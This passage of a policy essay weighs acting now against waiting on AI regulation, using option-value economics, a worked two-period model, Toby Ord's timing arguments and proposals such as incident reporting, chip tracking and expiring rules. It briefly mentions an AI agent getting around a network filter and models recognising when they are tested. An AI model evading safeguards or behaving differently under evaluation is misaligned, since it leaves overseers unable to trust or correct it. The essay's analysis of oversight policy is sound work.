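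The attack's effect is also hard to separate from that of other events. Voters were angry about data centres, Nvidia's scandal pushed chip controls forward, and OpenAI's September pause followed another incident, in which an agent got around a network filter. The company pauses are the clearest result of the attack, and they were temporary. The attack seems to have changed what politicians discuss and draft much more than what companies must do.

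If a worse accident happens in 2027, lawmakers will have bills ready, as Senator Kefauver did in 1962, and the Democrats who control Congress say they want to pass some. But Trump can veto them until January 2029. By then, even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability will have fallen about tenfold.

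## Whether it is better to act now or to wait and learn

Even if the window is closing, it may be better to wait, because a government that waits may find out that the danger was imaginary or that a different measure would work better. Acting now is better only if the risk of losing the chance outweighs the value of what people would learn in the meantime.

### What an open choice is worth

Economists worked out the basic reasoning in the 1970s for environmental decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) analyze irreversible projects. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If people expect to learn more about what a forest is worth, keeping it for now has extra value, because they can still decide to cut it down once they know more, whereas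 they can't undo cutting it down. Economists call this extra value option value, or quasi-option value.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows how this changes a decision, using the example of a forest whose owners don't yet know how valuable its ecology is. If they wait and it proves valuable, keeping the forest is worth 320 and clearing it 140. If it proves ordinary, keeping the forest is worth 60 and clearing it is still worth 140. If both outcomes are equally likely, owners who had to commit today to keeping the forest for good would expect to get 190. Owners who can wait would expect 230, because they will keep a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one. Clearing the forest today therefore makes sense only if doing so is worth more than 230, but owners who ignored the possibility of waiting would clear it for anything above 190.

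In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) stresses that postponing a decision has this value only if people learn something by waiting.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. People who want to restrain AI see building a dangerous model as the irreversible step, while their opponents may see passing a law that way. Parliament can repeal a law, but by then companies will have spent money complying with it, and officials and auditors will have built careers around it. Some effects also outlast a repeal. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), gives the example of American limits on chip exports. By 2035 they will have given China an extra reason, for 13 years, to build its own chip industry, and he thinks they may well have helped it get ahead.

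Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, put both kinds of irreversibility into one model. In an example with invented figures, a policy costs $2 billion and, if the government adopts it today, prevents an expected $2.5 billion in pollution damage, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it. But the damage per ton may turn out to be half or one and a half times the expected amount, and the government will learn which in ten years. If it can never recover the cost of the policy, waiting is better by $87 million. If it can recover 90 percent of the cost by cancelling the policy, acting at once is better by $98 million. If the pollution takes twice as long to disappear, acting at once is better even when the government can recover nothing. The example shows why it matters so much whether people can undo an early measure.

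### A two-period example

A simpler model fits the choice about AI. Suppose a measure costs c = 2 and would prevent a harm of H = 100 if the danger is real, which has probability p = 0.1. Anyone who waits will learn whether the danger is real, but there is a probability q that the measure will no longer work by then.

Acting now costs 2 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the danger turns out not to be real. If it is real, the government pays 2 if the measure still works and suffers the harm of 100 if it doesn't. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

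p × [(1 − q) × c + q × H] = 0.2 + 9.8q

Acting now is better if q, the chance that the window closes, is more than about 0.18. A chance of one in five is therefore enough. Ord gives the same estimate for the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

Suppose that people know too little to aim the early measure well, so it works only half the time. The expected loss from acting now is then 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 7, so acting now beats waiting only if q is more than about 0.69. The table shows how high q has to be for other estimates of the danger.

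| Chance that the danger is real | Act now if q exceeds (early measure always works) | Act now if q exceeds (early measure works half the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.53 |

Someone who thinks the danger is probably real should act almost at once if they have a measure that works. If the measure works only half the time, they should still wait unless the window is more likely than not to close. Raising the harm from 100 to 1,000 has a similar effect. The figure in the 10 percent row falls from 0.18 to 0.02 in the middle column, but only from 0.69 to 0.52 in the last one. When the harm is very large compared with the cost, acting early is better if it is less likely to fail than the window is to close. People who call for urgency often point to the size of the catastrophe, but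 this helps their case much less if they don't know what would prevent it.

The model makes two simplifications that favour waiting. First, it assumes that later action always works while the window is open. If it works only 80 percent of the time, the threshold for the badly aimed measure falls from 0.69 to 0.62. Second, it assumes that a government that acts early cannot try again. If it can, and knows when its first attempt has failed, the cost of acting now becomes 2.1 + 4.9q and the threshold falls to 0.39. A government that can correct its mistakes therefore has much more reason to start early, as Collingridge's advice would suggest.

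Setting the cost at 2 also favors early action. That figure might suit a reporting rule, but a long prohibition on superintelligence could mean giving up cures for diseases. If the measure had a cost of 20, acting now would never be worthwhile at p = 0.1, because the expected harm is only 10.

### Whether waiting would teach anything

The model also assumes that waiting reveals whether the danger is real. If people learned nothing, they would have to decide later with the same 10 percent estimate. The expected loss from waiting would then be 2 + 8q, which is never less than the loss of 2 from acting now with a measure that works.

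Ord thinks the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive will probably last until the events are upon us, when it will be too late for anything but "knee-jerk responses". He compares officials who treat uncertainty as a reason to delay with a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Researchers seem to be learning what is wrong with current models and how to correct some of it. Amodei complained that they could learn too little from the models available in 2023. Waiting may therefore make a measure better targeted even if it does little to show when advanced AI will arrive, which is a reason to treat uncertainty about what to do separately from uncertainty about timing.

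Ecologists can study a forest without cutting it down, but researchers learn about the dangers of advanced AI partly by building more advanced AI, and doing so may close the window. A halt would reduce that risk, but it would also slow the learning. The best time to learn is when models are capable enough to show the faults that matter but still too weak to do irreversible damage. Amodei thinks that time is now, though nobody can be sure that it is or how long it will last.

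### Ord on early and late work

Researchers face a similar question about when to do their work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered it for efforts to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. He argued that the further off a risk is, the harder it is to see what work will help. Someone who spent ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe might discover that the danger lay in another part of AI, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation was more important. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

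Other kinds of work gain from an early start. A group heading in the wrong direction loses less if it finds out early. People who train early have longer to use their skills. Ord also thought that an hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse. He was less sure how much weight to give to research whose steps have to be done in order. Adding people at the end can't fully make up for a late start on such research, but he did not know how many years ahead it needed to begin.

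He advised spending the following decade mostly on finding the right direction and building up people, money and influence, and leaving more of the specific research until later. He allowed for some early research, for example to find out whether a risk was credible or to attract other academics.

The years since partly support him. Nobody in 2014 could study the faults of today's language models, because Google did not publish the transformer until 2017. Fields also grew as he had hoped. In 2026 he recalled not knowing, about ten years earlier, what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. He said it now has hundreds of practitioners. A field like that takes years to build, so if people had waited for clear signs of danger in 2026 before starting to build it, they would have had far fewer experts to call on.

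But the advice assumed that advanced AI was decades away. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same odds by 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. His own median date for transformative AI is now 2038. Although the definitions differ, the expected date has hardly changed, and it is now only about 12 years away. By his reasoning, much more of the effort should now go into specific problems.

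He still doesn't think that everyone should work as if only a year or two remained. He gives an 80 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. A book, for instance, takes about five years to have much influence. He estimates a one-in-five chance that the book's influence would come too late, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may neglect projects that take five years or more.

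### Help that arrives with the danger

In 2014 Ord also mentioned that later researchers might do the same work more easily with tools built in the meantime. That argument is much stronger now that the tools include AI agents. At the prices in Anthropic's study of automated safety research, one hour of a person's work costs about as much as 37 hours of an agent's. Someone who expects agents to get cheaper and better might reasonably save their money and wait.

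But an AI able to do most safety research could probably also do much of the research that makes AI more capable. Barnett counts such an AI as dangerous because of the successors it could help build. He adds that the incentives to develop one may be especially strong, since its danger may be less apparent than that of a model that can do harm directly. AI's help with safety research might therefore arrive only when the window is already closing. If AI made both kinds of research ten times as fast, safety researchers would get more done each month, but no more before each new advance in capability. Legislatures would fall further behind, because voters and committees would not speed up tenfold.

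Safety research could still benefit if developers gave it more of their computing power, or if they slowed work on capabilities while AI agents helped with safety. People can prepare for both decisions now. They can also write the tests that the agents will need, since agents can't work on a fault that nobody knows how to measure. This preparation is a better use of early effort than trying to solve every problem by hand, though it relies on the agents' results being trustworthy.

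### Measures that make sense under uncertainty

Some measures are worth taking early, however serious one thinks the danger is, because they are cheap, easy to reverse or likely to produce useful information. For example, requiring companies to report their models' capabilities and any serious incidents gives a government better evidence for its next decision. Evidence that models are safer than critics feared would strengthen the case against stricter rules, while evidence of the opposite would help lawmakers target those rules better.

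Such duties can still fail. In the white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that companies adapt to rules and may meet the formal requirements without reducing the harm. They might, for instance, split up a system so that each part stays below a legal threshold. He concludes that governments should treat rules as experiments, watch what happens and revise them. A duty to publish test results is easier to revise than a ban that has closed down an industry.

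Chip tracking reveals less about whether AI is dangerous, but it helps keep the option of restraint. In the two-period example, each cut of ten percentage points in q reduces the expected loss from waiting by about 1, which is half the cost of the full measure. A tracking system that achieved this for 0.2 would save about five times its cost. Tracking is also easier to start now than later, because chips sold without trackers may stay in use for years.

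A rule can also have an expiry date, so that it ends unless lawmakers renew it. This makes it easier to remove a rule based on a mistake, but does not guarantee that anyone will look at the evidence. The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" began in 1994 and lapsed after ten years when Congress did not renew it. Congress also set an end date for 16 surveillance powers it granted after the attacks of September 2001, then made most of them permanent in 2006. The delay in safety rules for space passengers, which inspired Thierer's proposal for AI, was meant to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it to 2028. An expiry date for an AI rule would be more useful if the law also required an independent review some months beforehand, with access to the companies' reports. Otherwise a useful rule could lapse because Congress was busy.

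*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, which depends on whether an action's effects would fade by themselves and whether people could reverse them if they tried. A reporting rule is quite reversible by both measures. The reversibility of a requirement to keep models' reasoning readable is less clear, because companies that obeyed it might fall behind competitors elsewhere, though they could change their designs if the rule ended. According to the podcast page *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord already favours a ban on reasoning that people can't monitor, although he thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away.

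People who think the danger is close may find these measures too weak. A company that reported training a dangerous model would still have the model. Chip trackers don't stop researchers from finding more efficient algorithms. Barnett himself warns that a regime may fail to preserve the option of restraint if it still lets someone develop a catastrophically dangerous model. If Christiano is right that the risk could become serious within 6 to 12 months, the government would learn very little in time from a reporting system that took a year to set up. A weak law could also make a stronger one less likely by letting politicians claim they had dealt with the problem.

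A modest law can sometimes lead to a stronger one. The FDA's limited power to object to new drugs was enough to keep thalidomide off the American market, and Congress built on it in 1962. An emergency power to suspend a model's development could play a similar role for AI, and it imposes little burden until someone uses it. But it would be useless if the danger arrives without visible warning, which is a real possibility because models can often tell that they are being tested. Anyone who expects no warning has to argue for burdensome measures now and needs good evidence that they would work.
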